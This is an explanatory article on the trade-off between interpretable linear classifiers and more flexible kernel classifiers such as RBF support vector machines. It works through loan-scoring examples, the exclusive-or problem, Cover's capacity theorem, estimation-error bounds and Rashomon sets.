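# Interpretable linear models and high-accuracy kernel models in classification: the accuracy-interpretability trade-off

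## Linear classifiers, kernel classifiers and the claimed trade-off

In machine learning, classification is the task of learning from past cases how to assign a new case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a bank sorts loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default, and a mail service separates spam from other mail. A feature is one measured input, such as an applicant's income or the count of a word in a message. Each case consists of a list of feature values, x, and a label for its class, y, which by convention is +1 or −1 in two-class problems. A classifier is a rule for predicting y from x.

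The accuracy-interpretability trade-off is the claim that classifiers people can understand predict less accurately than those they cannot. Linear and kernel classifiers are convenient for testing this claim because the support vector machine, a widely used method, comes in both forms.

Researchers fit a classifier on training data and judge it on test data not used in the fitting. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) describes a 1970s project on recognising chlorine compounds from their mass spectra. He trained on 25,000 compounds of known structure and tested on another 5,000. With smaller data sets, researchers usually hold out a random tenth, train on the rest, and average the results over many repetitions.

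Accuracy is the share of test cases that a classifier labels correctly. It can be high even for a useless model. If 5% of borrowers default, a rule that predicts repayment for everyone is 95% accurate. Many studies therefore also report AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, while random guessing and the rule that predicts repayment for everyone both have an AUC of 0.5.

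### The linear decision function

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the sum passes a threshold. In the notation of Yuan, Ho and Lin, in *Recent Advances of Large-scale Linear Classification*, the score is

d(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant that sets the threshold. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Training picks the weights that keep errors on the training data small, usually with a penalty on large weights. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine are both of this form, and differ in how heavily they penalise each error.

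Suppose a lender uses three features, and training has produced the weights below (the numbers are invented). An applicant earns 50,000 a year, has held the same job for four years and has missed one payment.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, in thousands | 50 | 0.04 | +2.0 |
| Years in current job | 4 | 0.10 | +0.4 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −0.80 | −0.8 |
| Constant b | | | −1.5 |
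| Score | | | +0.1 |

The score is just above zero, so the lender approves the loan. The last column also explains the decision. Income raised the score the most, and the missed payment brought it down almost to the threshold. A second missed payment would have lowered the score to −0.7, and the applicant would have needed another 17,500 of income to return to the threshold. The rate at which one feature offsets another is the same for every applicant, whatever their other features.

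Medical statisticians present the same information in a nomogram, a chart with one scale per feature. A doctor reads the points off each scale and adds them up. *Explaining Support Vector Machines* (Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues, 2016) shows a nomogram for a logistic regression that predicts diabetes. The length of each scale reflects how much that feature can change the total, and glucose, body mass index and a score for family history stand out.

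### The kernel decision function

Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, loosely describe a kernel classifier as choosing the label that makes a new case similar to the training examples. The kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity between any two cases. A popular choice is the RBF, or Gaussian, kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). It equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards zero as they move apart, and γ controls how quickly it falls.

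The crudest version compares the new case's average similarity to the positive examples with its average similarity to the negative ones. A support vector machine instead gives each training case its own weight, α:

d(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b

Here xᵢ is a training case and yᵢ is its label, so past repayers raise the score and past defaulters lower it. Each α lies between zero and an upper limit that the modeller sets. Lowering this limit keeps the boundary smoother by reducing the influence of a few hard-to-classify cases.

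Training cases with an α of zero drop out of the sum, and the rest are the support vectors. When a boundary can separate the two classes completely, the method picks the one with the widest clearance on either side, and the support vectors are the cases at the edge of that clearance. When the classes overlap, the support vectors also include cases inside the clearance or on the wrong side of the boundary. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) shows that, for separable data, training again on just the support vectors gives the same classifier.

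Now take the same loan applicant. Suppose four past applicants are support vectors, each with α = 1, and that b = −0.2 and γ = 0.5. Because the features come in different units, the distances below use income in tens of thousands and job tenure in two-year units.

| Past applicant | Income, in thousands | Years in job | Missed payments | Outcome | Similarity | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
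| No. 12 | 45 | 4 | 1 | repaid | 0.882 | +0.882 |
| No. 87 | 60 | 6 | 1 | repaid | 0.368 | +0.368 |
| No. 143 | 50 | 2 | 2 | defaulted | 0.368 | −0.368 |
| No. 301 | 30 | 4 | 1 | defaulted | 0.135 | −0.135 |

The effects add up to 0.747, and adding b brings the score to about 0.55. The lender approves again, but the natural explanation is now that the applicant closely resembles No. 12, who repaid, and has much less in common with No. 301, who did not.

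No row of this table gives a contribution for income, but we can calculate how the score changes when only income changes. The applicant would score −0.92 at an income of 30,000, −0.07 at 40,000, 0.55 at 50,000 and 0.50 at 60,000. The first extra 10,000 adds 0.85, while the last slightly lowers the score because it moves the applicant away from No. 12 faster than it brings them closer to No. 87. The effect of a raise in the kernel model depends on the applicant's starting income and job history, whereas every extra 10,000 adds 0.4 in the linear model.

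An explanation by past cases has some value. Van Belle and colleagues note that it is close to how doctors judge a patient by comparison with earlier ones. With four support vectors, the explanation is also complete. But a model trained on a real loan book can have thousands, and a lender who cites only the three nearest leaves out most of the sum that determines the classification.

A kernel classifier is still linear, but in a larger space. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with the kernel (x·x′ + 1)². Using it is equivalent to replacing the original features with a longer list (a constant, the features themselves, their squares and all their pairwise products) and fitting a linear classifier to that list. Three loan features become ten, among them income multiplied by missed payments. The kernel gives the same score without constructing the list, a shortcut known as the kernel trick.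 For the RBF kernel the list is infinitely long, so the weights exist mathematically but can't be written out in full. A flat boundary in the larger space can be curved in the original features, which is why a kernel classifier might be more accurate.

Van Belle and colleagues tried to explain trained kernel models feature by feature. They expanded the score into terms that depend on one feature, terms that depend on two, and a remainder that depends on three or more. People can plot the one- and two-feature terms, so the model is interpretable if the remainder is negligible. The remainder is zero for linear kernels and for polynomial kernels up to the second degree. For the RBF kernel, it depends on how the model is tuned, and a wider kernel (a smaller γ) is more likely to be explainable.

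This debate often includes two other families of model, ensembles and additive models. An ensemble combines many models, usually decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. A random forest grows each tree with some randomness and combines the trees' votes, while gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. An additive model replaces each weight of a linear model with a curve, so the contribution of income, for example, can rise steeply and then level off. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) credits additive models with most of the readability of linear ones, since their basic form leaves out interactions between features. Some versions add terms for pairs of features.

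### What "interpretable" can mean

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of simple models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its computation without a second model to explain it. This definition doesn't specify what following a computation involves. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton found that researchers used "interpretability" for several properties, and he distinguished three kinds of transparency.

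*Simulatability* means that a person can use the inputs and parameters to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A person can easily do this for the three-feature loan model, but not for a linear text classifier with a weight for each of 50,000 words, even though every step is simple arithmetic.

*Decomposability* means that each part of the model has a plain meaning of its own. The weight on missed payments has such a meaning. So does an α in a kernel model, but it measures how much a past applicant counts, and the lender can't learn anything about income from it. Linear models can lose this property too if their inputs are so elaborate that nobody can describe them, because the weights on those inputs are then unintelligible as well.

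*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, while deep neural networks have no comparable guarantee. Kernel machines do as well as linear models here. Training a support vector machine is a convex optimisation problem, so every local optimum is also a global one, and *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* includes a proof for separable data that every optimal set of α values defines the same classifier. However, users of a kernel model lose the ability to simulate it and to read its parts.

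Authors disagree about where familiar models belong. According to *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a linear regression or a decision tree is always simulatable and a neural network never is. Lipton argues that no model family is intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep tree or a linear model with a huge number of features. That seems right, given what simulating the 50,000-word classifier would involve. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses the three senses to sort the methods in a large benchmark. It places decision trees under simulatability but logistic regression and additive models under decomposability. It also counts the nearest-neighbour method as interpretable, under algorithmic transparency. That method classifies a case by the training examples closest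 to it, much as a kernel machine does, so which models count as readable is partly a matter of convention.

Measuring interpretability directly would require testing models with people, and the results would vary with the people. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, point out that a model can be clear to one audience and unintelligible to another. Most studies instead count the non-zero weights in a linear model, the rules in a list, or the nodes in a tree. Billa and colleagues give the practical reason that a comparison across hundreds of data sets needs a measure a computer can apply consistently. The psychological argument for counting goes back to George Miller's estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two.

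Size is also a useful measure of interpretability because an algorithm can optimise it. Ustun and Rudin train linear classifiers by minimising the error rate plus a fixed penalty for each non-zero weight. With a penalty of 0.01, a feature stays in the model only if it raises training accuracy by at least one percentage point. The modeller therefore sets the trade-off in advance by choosing the penalty. But a count of weights is only a proxy for interpretability. It doesn't measure whether the features mean anything to the reader, and Ustun and Rudin note the concern that very sparse models oversimplify complicated problems. Counts also can't be compared across different kinds of model, since nobody knows how many tree nodes are as hard to follow as ten weights.

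### Where the trade-off claim comes from

The classic statement of the trade-off is in Breiman's 2001 paper, which attacked his own profession. He divided statisticians into two cultures. He estimated that 98% of them assumed a simple model of how nature produced the data, often a linear or logistic regression, and drew conclusions from its weights. The other 2% treated nature's mechanism as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted. Breiman sided with the 2% but accepted that their approach had a drawback, which he called the Occam dilemma: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods."

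Breiman illustrated the trade-off with school grades. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once shown Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal trials, and they followed it well enough to recognise the slow district. He gave random forests, his own invention, an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because a vote among a hundred trees is very hard to trace.

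The figures behind the grades come from ten data sets. Moving from one tree to a forest cut the test error from 12.4% to 3.4% on images of letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer cases, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. On four of the larger sets, the forest also ranked first against 18 classifiers from an earlier comparison, including linear discriminant analysis. These results mostly compare single trees with many trees. For linear models against neural networks, Breiman remarks in his discussion of the dilemma that linear regression is usually less accurate.

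Fifteen years later the idea became a premise of government research funding. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited proposals for making machine learning more explainable, and its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) asserts an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. It lists support vector machines and random forests among the newer techniques that are more effective and more opaque. The next day the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed prospective bidders a chart of accuracy against explainability. The chart is labelled "notional" and includes neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and decision trees, but no linear classifier by name. Rudin calls the belief in a necessary trade-off a myth,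 and objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes have no units.

The dispute is about the accuracy gap, which is the test performance of the best black-box model minus that of the best interpretable model on the same data. Its size depends on which models an analyst counts as interpretable, and Breiman counted few. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that by "simple" he meant only linear models and trees grown by the rough search methods that 1980s computers could manage. A linear model that includes age must change its score by the same amount for each additional year, whereas an additive model can let the risk of reoffending fall through early adulthood and then level off, and still fit on a page. Someone who counts additive models as interpretable may therefore find a small gap where Breiman would have found a large one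 on the same data. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe a continuing disagreement between researchers who see an inverse relation between accuracy and explainability and others who consider the trade-off uncommon in practice.

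## Theory: why a straight boundary can cost accuracy

A linear classifier gives each feature a single weight, so it can't represent a feature that raises the score in some cases and lowers it in others. The smallest example is the exclusive-or problem, where a case is positive if exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present. Two drugs that each cure a disease alone but cancel each other out when taken together would fit this pattern.

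| x₁ | x₂ | Class | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | negative | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | positive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | positive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | negative | 1.5 (wrong) | −0.5 |

The linear score in the fourth column classifies three of the four cases correctly, and no other line does better. To classify all four, a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b would need b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 for the negative cases. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. The positive cases would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. These two results contradict each other. Two lines together solve the problem, as Scott (2001) points out in *CSCE 970 Lecture 4*, because the positive cases lie in a strip between them.

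The model in the last column solves it by adding one term, the product x₁x₂. The first drug now adds 1 to the score of a patient who isn't taking the second, and subtracts 1 from the score of a patient who is. This model is still linear in the three quantities x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, and a person can still read it. A modeller who suspects that two features interact can add their product by hand. *Large-scale Linear and Kernel Classification* (Lin, 2015) gives the example of weight divided by height squared, a useful new feature for judging whether someone is overweight. Adding features by hand is harder when a table has hundreds of them and nobody knows which combinations matter.

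### Adding every product

One response is to add all of them, along with the squares, which gives the longer list described earlier, known as the degree-2 expansion. It has (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 coordinates for n features, which is 231 for 20 features and 501,501 for 1,000. Adding products of three features raises the count for 1,000 features to about 168 million. *Training and Testing Low-degree Polynomial Data Mappings via Linear SVM* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2010) describes a language task with 46,155 features, for which the degree-2 expansion has over a billion coordinates. Only about 1.4 million of them had a non-zero weight after training, because most pairs of features never occurred together.

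The kernel trick avoids building this list. For two features,

(x·x′ + 1)² = 1 + 2x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′ + x₁²x₁′² + x₂²x₂′² + 2x₁x₂x₁′x₂′

We get the right-hand side by expanding each case into (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂), multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For the cases (1, 1) and (1, 0), the expanded lists give 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4, and the kernel gives (1 + 1)² = 4 without the expansion. With 1,000 features, the kernel needs about 1,000 multiplications per pair of cases instead of half a million.

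To classify a new case, a linear model does one multiplication per feature, whereas a kernel model has to compare the case with every support vector. According to Yuan and colleagues, the kernel model can need up to l times as much computation, where l is the number of training cases.

A modeller could still recover the 501,501 weights by adding up the expanded support vectors, each multiplied by its α and its label. Reading them at one per second would take almost six days and wouldn't show what any feature does, because each feature appears in 1,001 coordinates: by itself, squared, and multiplied by each of the other 999. The effect of a higher income, for example, would depend on all 1,001 of its weights and on the applicant's other 999 values.

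For the RBF kernel, the list of coordinates is infinite, and Lin writes it out for a single feature x. Apart from a common factor, the coordinates are 1, x, x², x³ and so on, with xᵏ multiplied by √((2γ)ᵏ/k!). With γ = 0.5, the first four multipliers are 1, 1, 0.71 and 0.41. With γ = 0.005, they are 1, 0.1, 0.007 and 0.0004, so the curved terms are much smaller than the linear one. This suggests that an RBF classifier becomes linear as γ shrinks.

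### How an RBF classifier turns into a linear one

Keerthi and Lin (2003), in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, proved that it does, provided the modeller raises the limit on the α values at the right rate. When γ is small, the kernel is approximately

K(xᵢ, x) ≈ 1 − γ‖xᵢ‖² − γ‖x‖² + 2γ xᵢ·x

Substituting this into the score ΣαᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b gives four sums. Training a support vector machine with a free constant b forces Σαᵢyᵢ = 0, meaning that positive and negative cases carry equal total weight. This removes the sum with the constant 1 and the sum with ‖x‖², because both are multiples of Σαᵢyᵢ. The sum with ‖xᵢ‖² is the same for every new case, so it merges into b. What remains is

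d(x) ≈ Σ(2γαᵢ)yᵢ xᵢ·x + b′

This is a linear classifier with weights w = Σβᵢyᵢxᵢ, where βᵢ = 2γαᵢ. The same substitution turns the RBF training problem into the linear one, since the constant and norm terms cancel there too. The only difference left is the limit on each training case's influence. If the RBF machine allows α up to C, it allows β up to 2γC. To approach a linear machine with limit C_L, the modeller must therefore set

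C = C_L/(2γ)

Keerthi and Lin write the kernel width as σ², which equals 1/(2γ), so their version is C = C_Lσ².

Of the four past loan applicants in the earlier example, two repaid and two defaulted, all with equal α, so Σαᵢyᵢ is zero as required. The table shows how much the new applicant's score changes for each extra 10,000 of income, with the same four support vectors and α = 1/(2γ).

| γ | α | 30,000 to 40,000 | 40,000 to 50,000 | 50,000 to 60,000 |
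|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.85 | +0.61 | −0.05 |
| 0.05 | 10 | +1.95 | +2.14 | +1.78 |
| 0.005 | 100 | +2.43 | +2.46 | +2.42 |
| Limit | | +2.50 | +2.50 | +2.50 |

At γ = 0.005 the effect of a raise is almost constant, and a lender could report it as a weight.

The limit C has to grow as γ falls. If the modeller leaves C fixed, the equivalent linear limit 2γC goes to zero, and the classifier eventually assigns every case to the larger class. If C grows faster than 1/γ, the boundary can keep some curvature. Chang and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Lippert and Rifkin that a suitable faster rate produces a polynomial classifier instead of a linear one.

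The exclusive-or problem shows how the RBF classifier loses the interaction between the two features as it becomes linear. With equal α values and b = 0, the score is α(1 − e^(−γ))² for each positive case and the negative of that for each negative case, so the classifier gets all four cases right for any γ above zero. But for small γ the score is about αγ². Since α is no larger than C_L/(2γ), the score can't exceed about C_Lγ/2, which approaches zero as γ does.

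Keerthi and Lin conclude that a thorough search over C and γ makes it unnecessary to try a linear machine, because the search already includes settings that behave almost exactly like one. In *Linear and Kernel Classification*, Huang and Lin extend this idea to a ranking by accuracy that "may hold in general", with linear classifiers at the bottom, low-degree polynomials in the middle and the RBF kernel at the top. They use the ranking as a quick test. If adding all the pairwise products of the features hardly improves on the linear model, they keep the linear model and skip the RBF kernel, which takes more computation.

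However, the theorem guarantees only that a good setting exists. The modeller has to find it using limited data, so the RBF machine may not be more accurate on a finite sample. Hsu, Chang and Lin (2003), in *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification*, warn that the RBF kernel is at least as good as the linear one only after a search over both settings. In their leukaemia example, with 72 patients and 7,129 features, the tuned linear machine classified 98.6% of held-out cases correctly and the tuned RBF machine 97.2%. The difference is one patient, which is too small to show that the linear machine is better, but the example shows that a tuned RBF machine isn't always more accurate.

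A wider search doesn't reliably fix this. Keerthi and Lin compared a grid of 441 settings with a 54-setting shortcut that first tunes a linear machine to find C_L, then varies γ along the line C = C_L/(2γ). Over ten data sets, the grid had the lower test error on three, the shortcut on two, and they tied on five.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Learning theory separates what a family of models can represent from what training can find. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare three rules. The best possible rule is f\*, the best rule within the chosen family is f_F, and the rule that training produces is f̂. If E is the expected error on new cases, then

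E(f̂) − E(f\*) = [E(f_F) − E(f\*)] + [E(f̂) − E(f_F)]

with both sides averaged over the random choice of training data. The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from the family being too restricted. The second is the estimation error, which comes from having only a sample to choose with. A larger family has a smaller approximation error but usually a larger estimation error.

If the four exclusive-or cases are equally common, the best possible rule makes no errors and the best line misclassifies 25% of cases. The approximation error is therefore 25 percentage points for the linear family, no matter how much data is available, and zero for the degree-2 family.

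For a model with d adjustable weights trained on m cases, Bottou and Bousquet give a simple upper bound on the estimation error, a constant times √(d/m). Expanding 20 features to degree 2 raises d from 21 to 231, counting the intercept, so keeping the same bound takes 11 times as much data. With 1,000 features, it takes 501 times as much.

Suppose the actual estimation error is 0.1 × √(d/m), and the best line on 20 features is two percentage points less accurate than the best degree-2 boundary. With 1,000 training cases, the estimation errors are 1.4 points for the line and 4.8 for the degree-2 model, so the line is more accurate. With 10,000 cases, the errors are 0.5 and 1.5, and the degree-2 model is more accurate. The crossover is at about 2,800 cases. The accuracy gap between two model families on the same problem can therefore change sign as the data set grows.

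Bottou and Bousquet call the √(d/m) rate pessimistic in many important cases, and the number of weights alone can't explain how well a model learns. The RBF kernel's feature space has infinitely many coordinates, yet the kernel learns well from modest samples. It can do so because training also penalises large weights, which effectively shrinks the family of candidate models. A lower C means a stronger penalty, so tuning C trades approximation error against estimation error.

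The RBF kernel's advantage is clearest when data are unlimited. *Support Vector Machines Are Universally Consistent* (Steinwart, 2002) proves that a support vector machine with this kernel and a suitably chosen penalty approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, whatever process generates the data. No linear classifier in the original features has this guarantee, as the exclusive-or problem shows. But the result doesn't establish how many cases a given problem needs.

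More data also makes the kernel model longer. Steinwart's *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines* shows that, for the standard support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the share of training cases that become support vectors tends towards twice the lowest achievable error rate as the training set grows. If even the best possible rule misclassifies 10% of borrowers, a kernel model trained on 100,000 past loans should have around 20,000 terms, while a linear model would still have one weight per feature.

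### When features outnumber examples

A straight boundary is much less restrictive when there are many features. Thomas Cover made this precise in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964) by counting how many labellings of m points a flat boundary can separate without error. Each point is labelled positive or negative, so there are 2ᵐ possible labellings. Cover assumed that the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line.

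Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Let L(m, d) be the number of separable labellings for a boundary with d weights, including the constant. Now add one more point. If some separating boundary for the old points can pass through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so L(m, d − 1) of the old labellings produce a second one. This gives

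L(m + 1, d) = L(m, d) + L(m, d − 1)

and repeating the step leads to

L(m, d) = 2 × [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, d − 1)]

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from a. For four points in the plane, m = 4 and d = 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. When the points are the corners of a square, the two missing ones are exclusive-or and its reverse.

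A linear classifier can separate every labelling of a set of points if it has at least as many weights as there are points. With twice as many points as weights, it can separate exactly half of the labellings. With 1,000 features, the share it can separate drops sharply around that level, from practically every labelling of 1,800 points to fewer than one in 10,000 labellings of 2,200. Cover therefore defined the capacity of a linear classifier as two randomly labelled points per weight.

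With 72 patients and 7,129 features, the leukaemia data are far below a linear classifier's capacity. If the patients are in general position, a linear classifier can fit their diagnoses perfectly, so a curved boundary cannot reduce the training error. It can help only by classifying new patients better, and its extra flexibility also gives training more ways to fit a boundary that classifies them worse. Text classification often has many features relative to the number of documents too, because each word is a feature. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, the accuracies of the linear and RBF machines were within one percentage point of each other on all five data sets with more than 20,000 features, all of which were document collections.

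But the same count shows why a perfect fit to the training data is weak evidence that a classifier will predict new cases well. The linear classifier could fit the 72 patients just as well if someone assigned the diagnoses by tossing a coin, and it would then predict new patients no better than chance. Curved boundaries can fit more randomly labelled cases with the same features. By Cover's count, a flat boundary on 20 features has a capacity of 42 random cases, and a degree-2 boundary has a capacity of 462. Keerthi and Lin note that an RBF machine can separate any labelling, as long as no two cases have identical features and C is large enough.

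Cover also calculated how often the training data leave the class of a new point ambiguous, meaning that some boundaries that separate the training data put the point on one side and others put it on the other. This happens exactly when a separating boundary can pass through the new point, so for a random separable labelling the probability of ambiguity is L(m, d − 1)/L(m, d). With many features, this probability stays close to 1 until there are two training cases per weight, then falls to about one half at three cases per weight and one tenth at eleven. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, extended the capacity result to curved surfaces, with the number of adjustable coefficients in place of the number of weights.

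These probabilities are too pessimistic for most real problems because they assume random labels. Cover's 1964 report explicitly leaves out two things that help in practice: cases of the same class tend to cluster, and training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes, as a support vector machine does by design. Whether a straight boundary predicts well with 7,129 features therefore depends on how the classes are arranged, which Cover's theorem doesn't address.

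### Why irrelevant features hurt the RBF kernel

Many wide tables contain features unrelated to the class. A linear classifier can give such a feature a weight near zero, although it estimates that weight from data and will get it slightly wrong. A plain RBF kernel has only one setting, γ, for all features. It measures similarity by the total squared distance, so an irrelevant feature adds as much to that distance as a relevant one on the same scale.

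In the exclusive-or problem, coding both features as −1 and +1 gives each a variance of 1, and the squared distance between two cases is 0, 4 or 8. Suppose we add 100 irrelevant features, each an independent bell-shaped measurement with the same variance. Together they add about 200 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 28 across pairs of cases, so two cases that agree on both relevant features will often be further apart than two that disagree.

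Changing γ doesn't solve the problem. With γ = 0.5, a typical similarity is around e^(−100), so each training case resembles only itself. According to Keerthi and Lin, when C is large, the classifier then gets every training case right by drawing a tiny region around each member of the smaller class and assigning everywhere else to the larger class. With γ = 0.005, similarities are large enough to be useful, but a disagreement on one relevant feature lowers the similarity by only 2%, while the irrelevant features typically change it by about 14%. Lowering γ further also pushes the classifier towards the linear limit, where it can't represent exclusive-or. A larger training set helps because the noise partly averages out over many support vectors, so the harm is greatest when data are scarce.

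Units cause a similar problem even when every feature is relevant. If a lender records income in pounds, a difference of 1,000 pounds adds a million to the squared distance, while one extra missed payment adds 1. Hsu and colleagues therefore advise rescaling every feature to a common range before training. On a particle physics data set with four features, rescaling alone raised an RBF machine's test accuracy from 66.9% to 96.2% at default settings.

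Rescaling makes the features count equally, which is still wrong if most of them are irrelevant. Hsu and colleagues suggest that with thousands of features, users may need to select a subset before training. Other kernels have a separate scale for each feature, learned in training, which can shrink the influence of irrelevant features.

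## Theory: when an equally accurate simple model should exist

No linear classifier can represent exclusive-or, but an interpretable model needn't be linear. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse how accuracy changes when a modeller insists on an interpretable model of any kind. They leave interpretability undefined and assume that someone can sort all the classifiers under consideration, a set H, into interpretable ones and the rest. The interpretable ones form a smaller set, H_I, such as the decision trees below a certain size. The modeller picks the classifier with the fewest training errors, either from H or from H_I.

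The model assumes that training cases and future cases are drawn independently from the same source. In its basic form, it also assumes that the search finds the true minimum. Each classifier is judged either interpretable or not, and this judgment can depend on the task and the audience but not on the training data. The judgment applies to the classifier as written, so one version of a formula can count as interpretable while an equivalent version doesn't. The model leaves out degrees of readability, disagreements between readers and explanations of single predictions.

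### When a restriction costs accuracy

As with any smaller family of models, the restriction never lowers the approximation error but often lowers the estimation error. The effect on accuracy depends on which change is larger, as in these invented examples (in percentage points):

| Situation | Rise in approximation error | Fall in estimation error | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample data, no good readable model | 4.0 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
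| Ample data, a good readable model exists | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scarce data, no ideal readable model | 4.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 |

With enough data, the restriction reduces estimation error by only a negligible amount, so it either lowers accuracy or makes no difference. With less data, it can improve accuracy, as in the earlier example, where the straight line was more accurate than the degree-2 boundary.

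However, a smaller set doesn't always have a smaller estimation error. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the error usually shrinks like √(C/m), where C measures the capacity of the set and m is the number of training cases, but can shrink like C/m if the set contains a nearly perfect classifier. Suppose H has a capacity of 100 and contains such a classifier, while H_I has a capacity of 10 and doesn't contain one. With 10,000 cases and ignoring constants, the estimation error is about 1 point for H and 3.2 points for H_I, so restricting the set to H_I raises both kinds of error.

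Since the model allows every outcome, it can't show how often a trade-off occurs. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly argues that a modeller can't determine from theory alone, before any learning, how restricted a model class should be.

### What counting models can guarantee

A standard bound gives a rough idea of how much the size of a class matters. For one fixed classifier, the chance that its error rate on n training cases differs from its true error rate by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). For a class F with |F| classifiers, the chance that any of them is off by more than t is at most |F| times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

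t = √((ln|F| + ln(2/δ))/2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class has a true error rate within t of its training error rate.

For example, consider scorecards with a fixed threshold that give each feature one of ten whole-number weights. There are 10⁶ such scorecards for six features and 10⁶⁰ for 60 features. With δ = 0.05, the bound in percentage points is:

| Training cases | 10⁶ models | 10⁶⁰ models |
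|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 26.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Dziugaite and colleagues show that the estimation error is at most twice the largest such difference. With 10,000 cases, a trained six-feature scorecard is therefore within 5.9 points of the best possible one, and a trained 60-feature scorecard is within 16.8 points.

These are worst-case bounds. They hold for any source of data and count two nearly identical scorecards as two separate chances of error, so the actual errors may be far smaller. The difference between the bounds therefore doesn't measure how much the smaller class reduces error. The class of RBF classifiers with real-valued weights is infinite, so this bound gives no guarantee for them, although they often predict well.

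*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) also measures interpretability by size, counting a function as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes it) is below a threshold. A short program can still be hard for a person to follow, though. The number of functions that qualify grows exponentially with the threshold. Picking out one of 10⁶ models takes about 20 bits and one of 10⁶⁰ takes about 200, and this tenfold increase in description length raises the bound less than threefold.

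### Rashomon sets

Restricting the choice of models from H to H_I loses little accuracy if H_I contains a model close to the best in H. Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) used this observation in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* to argue that accurate simple models exist.

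The Rashomon set contains all models in a class whose training loss is within a tolerance θ of the lowest in the class. For classifiers, the loss can be the error rate. If the best model misclassifies 20% of training cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model with a training error rate of up to 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

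The argument is simplest if the simple models are a random sample of the complex class. If the ratio is r, the probability that k random models include at least one good one is about 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. With a ratio of 1%, a sample of 500 has a 99.3% chance of including one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that nobody would choose simple models this way, but suggest that real simple classes may also be spread fairly evenly through complex ones.

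A second theorem assumes, instead of random sampling, that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ. If the loss changes smoothly from model to model and the Rashomon set is large enough, the set contains many simple models. Having many good models isn't enough without the assumption about nearby simple models. In the exclusive-or problem, for example, infinitely many RBF classifiers separate the classes perfectly, but no line does. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the error rate, which isn't smooth because a tiny change in a score can flip a label.

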